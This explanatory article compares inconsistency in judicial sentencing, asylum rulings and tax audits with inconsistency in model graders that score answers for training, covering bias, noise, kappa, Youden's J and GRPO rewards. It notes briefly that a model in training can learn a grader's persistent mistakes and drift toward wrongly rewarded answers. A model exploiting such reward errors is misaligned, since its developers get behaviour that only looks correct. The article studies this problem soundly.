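# Inconsistent decisions in courts and in model graders used for training

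## How courts and model graders decide, and how their inconsistency is measured

Adjudication is inconsistent when cases that are alike in every relevant way get different outcomes depending on who decides them or on which day. The classic example in American law is criminal sentencing, where two defendants with similar records and crimes can get very different prison terms. A related problem occurs in machine learning, where developers now use language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text, to grade other models' answers. A model used this way is called a model grader, or often an "LLM judge" in research papers. Developers only report some of these grades as test results, but they use others as rewards to train a second model, which can then learn the grader's mistakes.

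An adjudicator is a person or model that decides cases, such as a judge, a tax examiner or a model grader. Disparity is any measured difference in outcomes between adjudicators or groups, whatever its cause. Before calling a disparity a fault, we have to say which cases are alike. The U.S. Sentencing Commission, the federal agency that writes the sentencing guidelines, concedes that "similar treatment for similar offenders" leaves open who counts as similar. It holds that a sentence should depend only on the seriousness of the offence, the offender's risk of committing new crimes, or some other legitimate purpose of sentencing, and it considers disparity from any other source unwarranted.

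### Sentences, asylum rulings and tax audits

A federal judge decides a sentence in two steps, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026). The judge first uses the sentencing guidelines to find a range in months, from a table of 258 boxes that combines an offence level (1 to 43) with a criminal history category (I to VI). The judge then weighs a list of factors that Congress wrote into the statute, and may go above or below the range. This is called a variance, and judges used it in about 33% of sentences in 2024. They have been free to do so since *United States v. Booker* (2005), in which the Supreme Court held that binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial because judges could raise sentences based on facts that no jury had found. Until November 2025, judges also considered "departures" provided for in the guidelines manual, after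 finding the range and before weighing the statutory factors. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025) explains that this step was removed because courts had come to rely on variances instead.

Police, prosecutors and probation officers settle much of a federal sentence before the case reaches the judge. The U.S. Sentencing Commission described how in a review from the years when the guidelines still bound judges. Police officers who know the drug quantities that trigger longer terms can keep buying from a dealer until the total is high enough. Prosecutors choose the charges, some of which carry a mandatory minimum, and bargain with the defence over facts such as the amount of drugs or the presence of a gun. Probation officers write the report from which the judge learns about the offence. In some districts they investigate for themselves, while in others they copy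 the prosecution's version. These decisions affect nearly every federal sentence, since 98% of cases in fiscal 2025 ended in a guilty plea, according to the Commission's *2025 Annual Report*. They also make inconsistency harder to measure, because prosecutors may charge the same conduct differently and identical sentences may follow quite different conduct.

Asylum protects people who fear persecution at home because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership in a particular social group. Someone who is not facing deportation applies to U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services, where an asylum officer interviews them. The officer may grant asylum "as a matter of discretion" (American Immigration Council, *Asylum in the United States*, 2025). If the officer does not, an applicant without legal status goes to immigration court. A July 2026 rule allows the agency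 to refer some applications straight to the court without an interview (Council on Foreign Relations, *How the U.S. Asylum Process Works*).

In immigration court, a single judge who works for the Justice Department hears the asylum claim, and a government lawyer argues the other side. The applicant carries the burden of proof and must find a lawyer or go without one. The judge hears witnesses and rules. Either side can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, and the applicant can then appeal to a federal appeals court. The Congressional Research Service's *Asylum Process in Immigration Courts and Selected Trends* (2025) reports that since April 2025 official guidance has let judges reject a legally deficient application without a hearing. Judges have nothing like the sentencing table to narrow their choice, and officials may refuse even an applicant who meets the legal definition of a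 refugee.

Comparisons of asylum judges' grant rates depend on which decisions are counted. In the Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 Immigration Court Data*, 12% of the 267,284 asylum decisions were grants and 31% were denials. More than half of the cases ended some other way. The grant rate is about 28% if only grants and denials are counted.

The IRS, the federal tax agency, closed 497,621 audits in fiscal 2025, according to its *Compliance presence*. Its computers score returns against norms for similar returns, which the agency derives from audits of a random sample. The agency's *The Examination (Audit) Process* (2006) describes how staff then screen the highest-scoring returns, pick some for audit and mark the items most likely to need review. Tax examiners, who need no accounting skills, audit simple returns by post. Compliance officers interview taxpayers at an IRS office,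 and revenue agents, the most highly trained, audit the most complex returns at the taxpayer's place of business. The employee doing the audit decides whether the taxpayer's documents support the return and proposes a change if they do not. A taxpayer who disagrees can ask for a conference with a manager, appeal within the agency or go to court. Because harder returns go to different staff, anyone comparing employees' raw results would mistake differences between returns for differences between people.

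### From a grader's verdict to a reward

In the simplest of the standard formats for model grading, the grader scores one answer to one question. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models this way to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Their graders estimated the probability that an answer was correct and accepted the answer if that probability reached a threshold. An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering raised the expected reward only where the model was right more often than not. The threshold works rather like a judge's severity. With one grader, a threshold of 0.5 accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and in some runs the researchers raised it until only 35% passed.

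A grader can also compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A developer can turn these comparisons into rewards by counting how many rivals each answer beats. This format is open to position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. Researchers check for it by showing each pair in both orders. Every format is open to prompt sensitivity, which means that the verdict changes when someone rewords the instructions without changing their meaning.

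For longer work, developers write a rubric, a list of items that the grader marks one by one. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) used rubrics to grade whole projects with several current models, with about 600 gradings per grader. When a grade was unreadable or left an item unmarked, the researchers asked the grader again. This happened in 49 of Haiku 4.5's gradings and never with three of the other graders, including Opus 5.5.

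Training then turns the grades into changes in the model. A widely used method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break down into four steps. The model in training produces a group of answers to the same question. The grader gives each answer a reward, r. The training program compares each reward with the rest of the group and computes the answer's advantage:

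advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The program adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Finally, it adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The rewards that drive these adjustments are the training signal.

Suppose a model gives eight answers, two right and six wrong, and the grader gives a reward of 1 to each right answer and 0 to each wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If the grader mistakenly marks one wrong answer as right, the mean rises to 0.375 and the advantages of all eight answers change. The two right answers fall to +1.29, the mismarked answer rises to +1.29, and the other five wrong answers fall to −0.77.

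Subtracting the mean corrects for a grader that is equally generous or harsh to every answer in the group. If the grader gives each answer an extra point, the mean also rises by a point and training is unaffected. A defendant gets no such correction for a harsh judge. Subtracting the mean helps less when the grader only accepts or rejects answers, because a stricter threshold changes which ones pass. If all of them pass, or none do, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

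### Bias, noise and the parts of noise

Bias is error that runs in the same direction on average. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein compare it to a shooting team's shots clustering away from the bull's-eye, so that a bystander could predict where the next one will land. Noise is unwanted scatter in decisions on cases that should come out the same, and it has three parts.

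- Level noise arises because some adjudicators are harsher on average than others.
- Pattern noise arises because adjudicators differ lastingly over which kinds of case deserve harshness.
- Occasion noise appears when the same adjudicator decides the same case again and comes out elsewhere. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives the example of a radiologist who reads one mammogram differently on different days.

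A 1974 study by the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, found both the level and pattern parts of inconsistency. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's summary, the researchers sent judges reports based largely on 20 actual cases and asked what sentence they would impose. A few judges were consistently more severe or more lenient than their colleagues. The Commission considered it more important that some judges were relatively lenient with drug traffickers and harsh with white-collar offenders, while others did the reverse.

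Suppose two judges each sentence the same two defendants. The defendants' crimes are equally serious, and the right sentence for each is 5 years.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Judge's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 4 years | 6 years | 5 years |
| Judge B | 8 years | 6 years | 7 years |

The four sentences average 6 years, one year more than they should, so the bias is 1. Noise is measured as variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The judges' own averages, 5 and 7 years, are each one year from 6, so level noise contributes a variance of 1. Each sentence is also one year from its judge's own average, because judge A is easier on case 1 than their own average and judge B is harder on it. This pattern noise contributes another 1, so the total noise is 2.

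Overall error comes out the same by a different route. The four sentences miss the right one by −1, +1, +3 and +1 years. The squares of these misses are 1, 1, 9 and 1, and their average, the mean squared error, is 3. That equals the square of the bias (1) plus the variance from noise (2), and the sum always works out:

mean squared error = bias² + level noise + pattern noise + occasion noise

with each kind of noise entering as a variance. To add occasion noise, suppose that each sentence also moves a year up or down with equal odds, depending on the judge's day. Over many such days the mean stays at 6, the variance grows by 1, and the mean squared error becomes 4.

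Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, that bias and noise are equivalent types of error in the mathematics of accuracy. In the example, taking a year off every sentence lowers the mean squared error from 3 to 2, and so does making the two judges equally severe on average. This equivalence depends on squaring the errors, which counts a miss of three years as nine times as bad as a miss of one. Someone who thinks it is three times as bad, or who thinks a sentence that is too long is worse than one that is too short, would weigh the errors differently.

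The example also assumes that there is a correct sentence. In real cases there is no agreed correct sentence, so nobody could calculate the bias in the table. The noise would still be 2, because calculating it requires only the sentences themselves. Studies of courts can therefore usually measure noise far better than error. Graders of factual questions are easier to study because an answer key provides the correct answers.

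Inconsistency is also hard to measure in courts because a real case normally gets one decision from one judge. Researchers can give the same file to many judges, as in the 1974 study, but judges may decide differently when a real defendant faces prison. Researchers can also compare the average outcomes of judges who draw their cases from the same pool. This works for level noise but can miss pattern noise entirely. If judges A and B had differed on each case but both averaged 6 years, the comparison would have shown no difference between them. Occasion noise is even harder to measure, since a judge who sees the same file twice may remember it. With a model grader, researchers can send the same answer again. The grader's agreement with itself on such repeats is called its test-retest reliability.

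### Agreement, kappa and Youden's J

A grader that gives yes-or-no verdicts can accept a bad answer, which is a false positive, or reject a good one, which is a false negative. One kind of error can be much more common than the other. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) tested exact match, a program that compares an answer with a reference text, and found that it rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. Many of the rejected answers were paraphrases.

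Youden's J combines the two kinds of mistake into one number, the share of good answers that a grader accepts minus the share of bad answers that it accepts. A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that accepts good and bad answers equally often has a J of 0, however many it accepts, and one that accepts bad answers more often than good ones has a negative J. For exact match in the example above, J is 67/115 minus 0, or 0.58. Rad and colleagues base their equation for learning from unreliable rewards on J.

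Most published tests of graders report something simpler, the percentage of verdicts on which the grader and a human agree. That figure flatters a grader when one verdict is much more common than the other, because two raters who both say "good" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The following three hypothetical graders each mark 100 answers that a human has already marked.

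| Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | Raw agreement | Kappa | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 85% | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 85% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The grader in the top row agrees with the human on 85 answers. The human calls 80% of the answers good and the grader accepts 85% of them, so they would agree on 71% by chance. The grader's agreement exceeds chance by 14 points out of a possible 29, which gives a kappa of 0.48. In the middle row, a grader that accepts every answer without reading it still reaches 80% agreement.

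The top row has a real counterpart. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 graders and reports a kappa of about 0.48 for "85% agreement" on MT-Bench, a common test in which graders compare pairs of answers. The paper's raw agreement figure leaves out pairs that humans called a tie, which probably raises it, so chance may not explain the whole gap between raw agreement and kappa.

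Kappa also changes with the proportion of good answers. If 95 of every 100 answers are good and the top-row grader's two error rates stay the same, raw agreement rises to 92% while kappa falls to 0.33 and J stays at 0.44. J is therefore more stable for comparing graders across different tests, although it too requires someone to judge which answers are good.

### Fresh and persistent errors

Kappa and J, when computed from a single pass over a set of answers, don't show whether a grader would make the same mistakes again. The grader draws a fresh error anew each time it grades an answer, so the mistake may disappear on a second grading. A persistent error recurs whenever the same answer, or the same kind of answer, comes up. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* separates the two by running a grader repeatedly. The average of its error over the runs is the systematic part,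 and the rest is fluctuation. Averaging more runs reduces the fluctuation but not the systematic part.

Persistent errors can look random. Yue and Vance built a grader that rewarded a wrong answer whenever a hash, a number produced by a fixed scrambling of the question and answer, fell within a certain 35% of possible values. The wrong answers it rewards follow no pattern, but it rewards the same ones every time. Other persistent errors affect a particular kind of question. When only scores above 0.98 passed, one of their ordinary graders rejected eleven of twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states, including "Rome" for the Roman Republic, which it had scored at 0.96.

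A second grader does not always help. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, the researchers planted seven faults, one at a time, in a project that had scored well, and had each model grade each faulty copy. Only one fault, the use of simulated data, lowered the score substantially.

The distinction between random and consistent errors hardly matters to a single defendant unless the case is decided again. Eight years in prison instead of five is the same injury whether the judge was having a bad day or always treats such cases that way. The distinction does matter for a model in training, which receives thousands of verdicts and changes in response to their sum. If two graders each accept 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, both have a J of 0.8. Suppose the first makes its errors at random each time it grades. Over many gradings, any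 good answer then earns the reward about nine times in ten, and any bad answer about one time in ten. The second grader accepts every bad answer of one particular kind, which makes up a tenth of all bad answers, and rejects the rest. Answers of that kind earn the reward every time, more often than good answers do, so training pushes the model towards them.

The parts of noise divide in the same way. Occasion noise consists of fresh errors. Level and pattern noise are lasting traits of particular adjudicators, and they count as scatter only because cases reach different adjudicators. If judge A retires and judge B hears every case, the sentences become 8 and 6 years, the bias rises from 1 to 2, and the mean squared error rises from 3 to 5. The level noise is gone because only one judge remains, but judge B's severity now affects every defendant. Likewise, a training run that uses one grader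 throughout has no level noise, but any severity or leniency in that grader affects every score.

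## Why some want inconsistency removed and others tolerate it

Someone who thinks unequal treatment is wrong in itself could prefer that judge B hear every case, despite the larger overall error, because both defendants would then face the same judge. That arrangement would not appeal to someone who cares mainly about how far each sentence is from the right one. American lawyers have argued over this choice since the early 1970s, mostly about federal sentencing, and people who train language models disagree similarly about noisy rewards.

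### Frankel's charge of lawlessness

Marvin Frankel became a federal trial judge in New York in November 1965 and had to sentence someone within a week or two. Frankel (1986) wrote that he had known nothing about penology or the philosophy of punishment, and that almost none of his colleagues were better prepared. The law gave judges very little direction. A convicted bank robber could get anything from 0 to 25 years, and Frankel soon concluded that the sentence depended less on the robber or the robbery than on the judge's own views and biases, which he called "the antithesis of a system of law".

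Frankel made the argument at length in *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order* (1973), which reported that judges were less bound by rules when sentencing people than when setting damages for a bent fender or a spoiled shipment of potatoes. In a passage that Time magazine quoted, he called judges' almost unchecked powers over sentences "terrifying and intolerable for a society that professes devotion to the rule of law". To Frankel, the rule of law meant impersonal rules that bind judges as well as everyone else. He therefore objected to sentences that came from a judge's discretion instead of such rules, whether or not they were too long or too short on average. By this argument, a court would still be lawless if its judges all happened to agree but no rule required them to.

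Frankel proposed a commission that would write sentencing guidelines, subject to the legislature's approval. He wanted judges to keep considering a defendant's personal circumstances, so sentences for the same crime could still differ, but the guidelines would suggest how much each circumstance should count. Congress adopted the idea in 1984. Two years later Frankel admitted that nobody yet knew whether the reform would work, but he was sure that at worst it would improve considerably on the "chaos of judicial discretion".

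Lawyers still make his charge. In *The New Lawlessness in Sentencing*, Meixner (2026) argues that a 2025 amendment leaves judges with total discretion and no guidance because it deleted the guidelines' advice on how to treat a defendant's background.

### Fifty judges and the same files

Frankel's book relied mainly on anecdotes. He then chaired the subcommittee that organised the Federal Judicial Center's 1974 study, in which 50 federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont sentenced the same defendants on paper. Partridge and Eldridge (1974) reported the results in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*. Each week for six weeks, the judges received five reports written by probation officers. The first twenty reports covered cases that probation offices had picked because they would not seem unusual to a judge. No judge received a file on a defendant they had sentenced in court.

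| Type of crime in the file | Harshest sentence | Median sentence | Most lenient sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion or racketeering | 20 years and a $65,000 fine | 10 years and a $50,000 fine | 3 years |
| Bank robbery | 18 years and a $5,000 fine | 10 years | 5 years |
| Income tax offence | 3 years and a $5,000 fine | 1 year and a $5,000 fine | 3 months and a $5,000 fine |
| Transporting stolen securities | 3 years | 3 years' probation | 1 year's probation |

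This spread reflects disagreement among many judges, not just a few eccentric ones. In the extortion case, twelve judges gave 15 years or more and twelve gave 8 years or less. The judges disagreed in 16 of the 20 cases about whether to send the defendant to prison. They still disagreed about prison in 12 cases after Partridge and Eldridge set aside the five harshest and the five most lenient sentences. Experienced judges agreed with one another no more than recent appointees did.

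Partridge and Eldridge ranked all 50 judges from harshest to most lenient in each of thirteen cases to find out whether some were consistently tougher than others. Twenty-nine judges had an average rank within three places of the middle, so their averages alone would have made them look similar. But 26 of those 29 were among the ten harshest in at least one case and among the ten most lenient in at least one other. Only two judges were consistently severe and one consistently lenient.

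Partridge and Eldridge thought that each judge might be following a rational and consistent approach that differed from the others'. If so, most of the scatter would be pattern noise. Their design could not establish this because no judge sentenced the same file twice, and some of the movement in the ranks may have been occasion noise. They also looked for groups of judges who were harsh and lenient in the same cases, and found none.

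Ten other files came in two versions that differed in one fact, such as whether the defendant had pleaded guilty or gone to trial, or whether the defendant was addicted to heroin. Judges disagreed about how to treat some of these facts, but settling those disagreements would hardly have narrowed the range of sentences, so a reformer could not expect a rule on one or two contested issues to fix the problem.

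The experiment may have exaggerated the disagreement, since nobody went to prison as a result. A few judges gave unlawful sentences, which suggests that they took less care than usual. Parole at the time also reduced real differences. In the extortion case, the sentences ranged from 3 to 20 years, but the time before the prisoner could first seek release ranged from 1 year to 6 years and 8 months. The experiment may also have understated the disagreement, because all the judges read the same report, whereas real probation officers may describe similar offenders differently. Partridge and Eldridge concluded that the disparity was a reasonably good approximation of what happened in court, except in the federal court in Brooklyn, where judges normally consulted two colleagues before sentencing.

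### The national survey of 1981

Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, extended the method to the whole country. The Justice Department funded the work to lay the groundwork for a sentencing commission. In the autumn of 1979, interviewers visited 264 federal judges and gave them sixteen invented cases. Each case was a card listing seven facts: the crime (bank robbery or fraud), the offender's age, criminal record and role, whether they had pleaded guilty, the money involved, and either the use of a weapon or membership of a criminal organisation. Every fact took one of two extreme values, such as no record or twelve arrests and four convictions. The researchers balanced these values across the cards to separate the effect of each fact from the effects of the others.

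The main analysis covered 208 judges, who gave an average prison term of 7 years. Differences between the cases accounted for 45% of the variance in prison terms. Another 21% was level noise, which is differences in the judges' average severity. The other 34% came from interactions, in which the effect of one thing depends on another. About 23 of those 34 percentage points were pattern noise, which arose because judges weighed the same fact differently. Half of this pattern noise came from the type of crime, since judges disagreed over how serious bank robbery was compared with fraud.

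Level and pattern noise made up about 44% of the variance, almost as much as differences between the cases. The paper's sums of squares imply that the two kinds of noise had a combined standard deviation of nearly 4 years, around an average of 7 years.

These percentages depend heavily on which facts and values were on the cards. The extreme values made the cases very different from each other, and with more similar cases the judges would have accounted for a larger share. But judges normally know far more than seven facts about a case, and fuller files might have removed some of the disagreement. Clancy and colleagues doubted this because earlier research had found that judges use only about five factors. They still warned against treating their figures as precise measures of disparity in real sentences.

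The survey also asked judges what they were trying to achieve. A majority named the same main goal in only three of the sixteen cases. Judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets tended to give the longest terms, and those who hoped to rehabilitate the offender tended to give the shortest. Clancy and colleagues concluded that judges were already following guidelines, which each had made for themselves. Frankel's supporters can take this to show that a defendant's sentence depended on one person's private rules, while defenders of discretion can say that the judges were exercising judgment and that the law had never specified which goal should come first.

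### Errors that fall on different people

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein draw on both studies in *Noise* (2021) to make the general case against inconsistency. They argue that errors in opposite directions do not cancel out. If two people each deserve 5 years but one gets 3 and the other gets 7, the average is right but both sentences are wrong. An insurance company that sets one premium too high and another too low loses the first customer to a competitor and loses money on the second.

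Errors do sometimes cancel. The prison system houses these two people for a total of ten years however the years are divided. Errors also cancel when several people judge the same case independently and someone averages their answers, which is one of the remedies *Noise* recommends. Averaging helps a defendant only if it happens before sentencing.

Kahneman and his co-authors accept that reducing noise can cost too much and that a badly designed rule can introduce bias. They treat these as objections to particular remedies, not to reducing noise in general. Their argument assumes that the two cases should have received the same sentence. If one judge was aiming at rehabilitation and the other at deterrence, and the law permitted both, the four-year gap might reflect a disagreement about punishment rather than an error by either judge.

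### The defence of discretion

Kate Stith, a Yale law professor, and José Cabranes, a federal appeals judge, wrote the best-known defence of judicial discretion, *Fear of Judging* (1998). Wright, reviewing the book in *Rules for Sentencing Revolutions*, compared Frankel to Thomas Paine and said many people had come to see his revolution as a Reign of Terror. Stith and Cabranes regarded a sentence as a moral judgment on a person, which must be made by another person who sees the defendant face to face and takes responsibility for the decision. They objected that the guidelines had replaced this judgment with arithmetic. They favoured reasoned decisions that appeal courts could examine, and did not want to return to unreviewable power.

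Stith (2008), in *The Arc of the Pendulum*, grants that disparity "unquestionably exists" but doubts that national rules can remove it. She defines discretion as the authority to refrain from using a lawful power. Federal criminal law covers so much conduct, and allows such heavy punishments, that nobody could enforce it fully. Somebody has to decide whom to charge and how severely to punish, and if a rule takes discretion away from judges, prosecutors gain it. Congress did not intend this result, and Frankel had not discussed it.

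Under the federal sentencing guidelines, a prosecutor could threaten a defendant with the full guideline sentence and then offer a way out. Alschuler (2005), in *Disparity*, compares this to a good-cop, bad-cop routine, with Congress and the Sentencing Commission as the bad cops. Only the prosecutor could request a reduction for a defendant's help in convicting someone else. Such reductions occurred in about 17% of cases, and no rule limited their size. Guilty pleas rose from 87% of federal convictions before the guidelines to 97%.

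Lawyers also found ways to bargain over the rules themselves. The U.S. Sentencing Commission describes "date bargaining", in which the two sides negotiate over when a crime took place so that a milder edition of the guidelines applies. Judges who departed from the guidelines had to give reasons that an appeal court could review, but prosecutors often dropped charges without explaining why publicly. Some of the inconsistency may therefore have moved to charging and bargaining, where it is harder to see. *Marvin, through the Looking-Glass* (Wroblewski, 2023), a retrospective on the author's career in federal sentencing, also lists the transfer of power to prosecutors among the results of the reform.

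TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that publishes figures on individual judges, defends discretion but also worries about disparity. In *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, TRAC writes that differences between judges are not in themselves unwarranted, and that no set of rules can replace judgment in the individual case. It also writes that a fair court system tries to keep judges from differing widely on similar cases.

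### Uniform sentences can be uniformly too long

Another objection is that uniformity is the wrong thing to measure. In 2019 the Sentencing Commission warned that sentences increasingly depended on the judge. Douglas Berman, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Law360 that disparity had generally come from judges trying to be more lenient than "indisputably overly severe guidelines". Nora Demleitner, who edited the *Federal Sentencing Reporter*, complained that the Commission paid more attention to uniformity than to the length of sentences.

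The equation for overall error shows that removing inconsistency can make decisions less accurate. Suppose that the right sentence for a crime is 5 years and the guidelines call for 8. Half the judges follow the guidelines and the other half give 5 years. The errors are 3 years and 0, so the mean squared error is 4.5, of which 2.25 is noise and 2.25 is the square of the bias. If Congress forces every judge to follow the guidelines, the noise disappears, but the mean squared error doubles to 9. The mistake also becomes harder to notice, because no judge gives the shorter sentence any more.

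The example works only because it assumes that 5 years is the right sentence. If 8 years were right, the lenient judges would be causing all of the error, and binding them would remove it. Berman's objection therefore depends on a view about how severe sentences should be, which cannot be inferred from the spread among judges. Frankel's argument does not require such a view, which is part of its appeal.

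### Equality under bad rules

Alschuler, a law professor at the University of Chicago, wants equal treatment as much as Frankel did, but he argues that the guidelines failed to deliver it and probably made matters worse. He points out that even a lottery treats everyone who draws the same number alike, and that we still call it unequal because the number someone draws shouldn't determine how they are treated. In his view, equality means applying a comprehensible moral principle, or a mix of principles, consistently to different cases.

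This makes it hard to prove that a set of rules has reduced disparity. In 1991 the Sentencing Commission compared sentences from before and after the guidelines, matching cases on facts the guidelines use, such as drug quantity. It reported that similar cases got more similar sentences under the guidelines. Alschuler objects that the Commission judged similarity by its own standard. Earlier judges may have sentenced equally dangerous or equally blameworthy offenders alike, and the comparison would have counted that consistency as disparity.

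He gives examples of the rules treating cases differently for no good reason. The original guidelines based sentences for selling LSD on the combined weight of the drug and its carrier. The sentence for selling 100 grams in sugar cubes was three times as severe as for the same amount on blotter paper, and nineteen times as severe as for the pure drug. The Commission later dropped this rule for LSD. In San Francisco, a 49-year-old dockworker with no criminal record drove a friend to a drug deal and got a mandatory ten years because the friend sold more than 50 grams of crack cocaine. The dockworker would have served much less time if his friend had sold less.

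Alschuler also describes the case of Michael Segal, an insurance broker convicted of fraud, whom he helped to defend. The government calculated a guideline sentence of 30 years to life, and the defence calculated less than 3 years. One disputed question, which could make a difference of 25 years, was whether state regulators had received an anonymous letter before Segal put the missing money back. This is an advocate's account of his own case, but it illustrates a weakness of detailed rules. Judges still have to decide how the rules apply, and a small disagreement over a yes-or-no finding can produce a very large difference in sentences. Researchers may overlook this difference because they count each judge's finding as a fact about the case.

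Federal cocaine sentencing gives the strongest reason to fear systematic error more than scatter. In 1986 Congress set the same mandatory minimum sentences for a given amount of crack as for 100 times as much powder cocaine, and the Sentencing Commission built the guidelines around those amounts. By Alschuler's figures, 81% of federal crack defendants were black. Before the guidelines, the average maximum sentence of those sent to prison was 50 months for white defendants and 53 months for black defendants. By the early 2000s, the averages were 46 and 83 months. The crack rule explains much of this gap, though not all of it, and judges could produce that part simply by applying the law consistently.

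These examples show that the federal rules were often bad. Alschuler also doubts that better rules could work, because a commission has to write them in advance and cannot foresee all the ways they will combine. The guidelines added time for using a weapon and for abducting a victim, and each addition seems reasonable. But most abductors use weapons, and the two additions together came to far more than the increase for inflicting a life-threatening injury. Alschuler thinks someone who simply considered what each offender deserved would probably not make that mistake.

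### The same disagreement about training

Researchers who train models on a grader's verdicts disagree about noisy rewards in a similar way. Some think the noise damages learning, especially on hard questions, where the grader can accept more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose a model is right once in 20 attempts, and the grader accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 45 right ones and 95 wrong ones, so about two-thirds of the rewards go to wrong answers.

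Others think the same numbers mostly imply slower learning. Any particular right answer still earns a reward nine times as often as any particular wrong one, so right answers should come to dominate over many rounds. Rad and colleagues take this position in *Rate or Fate?*. In their account of training, noise affects how fast a model learns, but the model still ends up with the right answers as long as the grader's Youden's J is above zero. If J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate.

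The claim that fresh errors cancel out is stronger for training than for courts, because a mismarked answer wrongs nobody and later verdicts can offset it. The defence of discretion has no close counterpart in training. Nobody thinks a grader has a right to its own view of whether an answer is correct, so the dispute is only about how much harm the errors do and how much effort should go into removing them.

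### Where the views part

One disagreement is about how much of the measured disparity is noise. The noise looks enormous in the identical-file studies. But Alschuler cites research on real sentences in three courts, where differences between judges explained less than 5% of the variation before the guidelines. The two results are compatible because real crimes differ in far more ways than sixteen cards do, and because research that compares judges' averages misses pattern noise, which was at least half of the noise in the 1981 survey. Even a perfect measurement would not show how much of the remaining disparity is principled disagreement that the law allows.

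People also disagree about whether noise averages out, which depends partly on who it affects. A defendant bears the full effect of an error in their own case, and an opposite error in someone else's case doesn't offset it. In training, errors can offset each other within the same model, but any that remain can affect everyone who later uses it. Rules also change who is affected. Judges who differ at random can harm defendants of any group, whereas a mistaken rule harms everyone it covers, who are sometimes mostly people of one race.

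The hardest question is whether past decisions can make new ones more consistent without preserving old errors. The Sentencing Commission said it based most of its first guidelines on past practice. According to Alschuler, it started from the average sentences of offenders who had gone to prison, although more than 40% of federal offenders had not, and then lowered the results by guesswork. He blames this method for substantial increases in federal sentences. Giving a model grader its past verdicts as examples, much like precedents, carries the same risk. If one of those verdicts is wrong, the grader may repeat the error on every similar answer.

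## How much outcomes depend on the judge or tax examiner

The 1974 and 1981 studies used cases on paper. To measure inconsistency in real decisions, researchers compare judges whose cases are randomly assigned. Federal courthouses in large cities generally assign criminal cases this way, and the Justice Department says its immigration courts do the same with asylum cases.

### Comparing judges who draw from the same pool

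Random assignment lets researchers compare judges the way a clinical trial compares drugs. Over hundreds of cases, each judge in a courthouse receives a similar mix of crimes, criminal records and prosecutors. If one judge still gives much longer sentences on average, the judge is the likely reason. Random assignment also balances unrecorded facts, such as how sorry a defendant seemed, which researchers can't adjust for statistically.

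Comparing judges' grant rates requires enough cases per judge. Suppose a judge would grant asylum to half of all applicants in the long run. In 100 cases, chance alone will usually put the judge's grant rate somewhere between 40% and 60%. In 25 cases, it could easily be between 30% and 70%. For this reason, TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) leaves out judges with fewer than 100 asylum decisions.

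The comparison also works only between judges in the same court, because grant rates depend heavily on the applicant's nationality. Most newly arrived Cubans live in Florida, while San Francisco and New York attract many immigrants from India. A Miami judge may refuse more claims than a New York judge because the claims are different.

With enough randomly assigned cases, researchers can estimate what share of the whole pool each judge would grant, but they can't tell from those shares how often two judges would agree. Two judges who each grant half of their cases might grant the same half and always agree, grant opposite halves and never agree, or decide each case at random and agree about half the time.

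### Fischman's bounds

In *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, Fischman (2014) defines inconsistency as the share of cases that two judges would decide differently if both heard every case separately. He works out how much inconsistency is possible given the two judges' average rates.

Suppose judge A would grant 30 of 100 cases and judge B would grant 60 of the same 100. The two judges would disagree on at least 30 cases and at most 90. They disagree on 30 if B would grant every case that A would, because B would also grant 30 that A would refuse. They disagree on 90 if they would grant none of the same cases, which is possible because 30 and 60 add up to less than 100.

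| | Both grant | Only A grants | Only B grants | Both refuse | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B grants everything A grants | 30 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 30% |
| A and B decide by separate lotteries | 18 | 12 | 42 | 28 | 54% |
| B grants nothing A grants | 0 | 30 | 60 | 10 | 90% |

For any two judges with grant rates p and q, the rule is:

|p − q| ≤ inconsistency ≤ the smaller of (p + q) and (2 − p − q)

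If the two grant rates add up to more than 100%, the judges must grant some of the same cases, so the limit is 2 − p − q.

The minimum is the difference between the two averages, which is the figure most studies of disparity report. It equals the true inconsistency only if the more generous judge grants every case that the stricter judge grants. This happens when both judges rank the cases by strength in the same order and differ only in how strong a case must be for them to grant it, so there is level noise but no pattern noise. Judges who weigh facts differently, as judges did in the 1981 survey, disagree more often than the difference between their averages.

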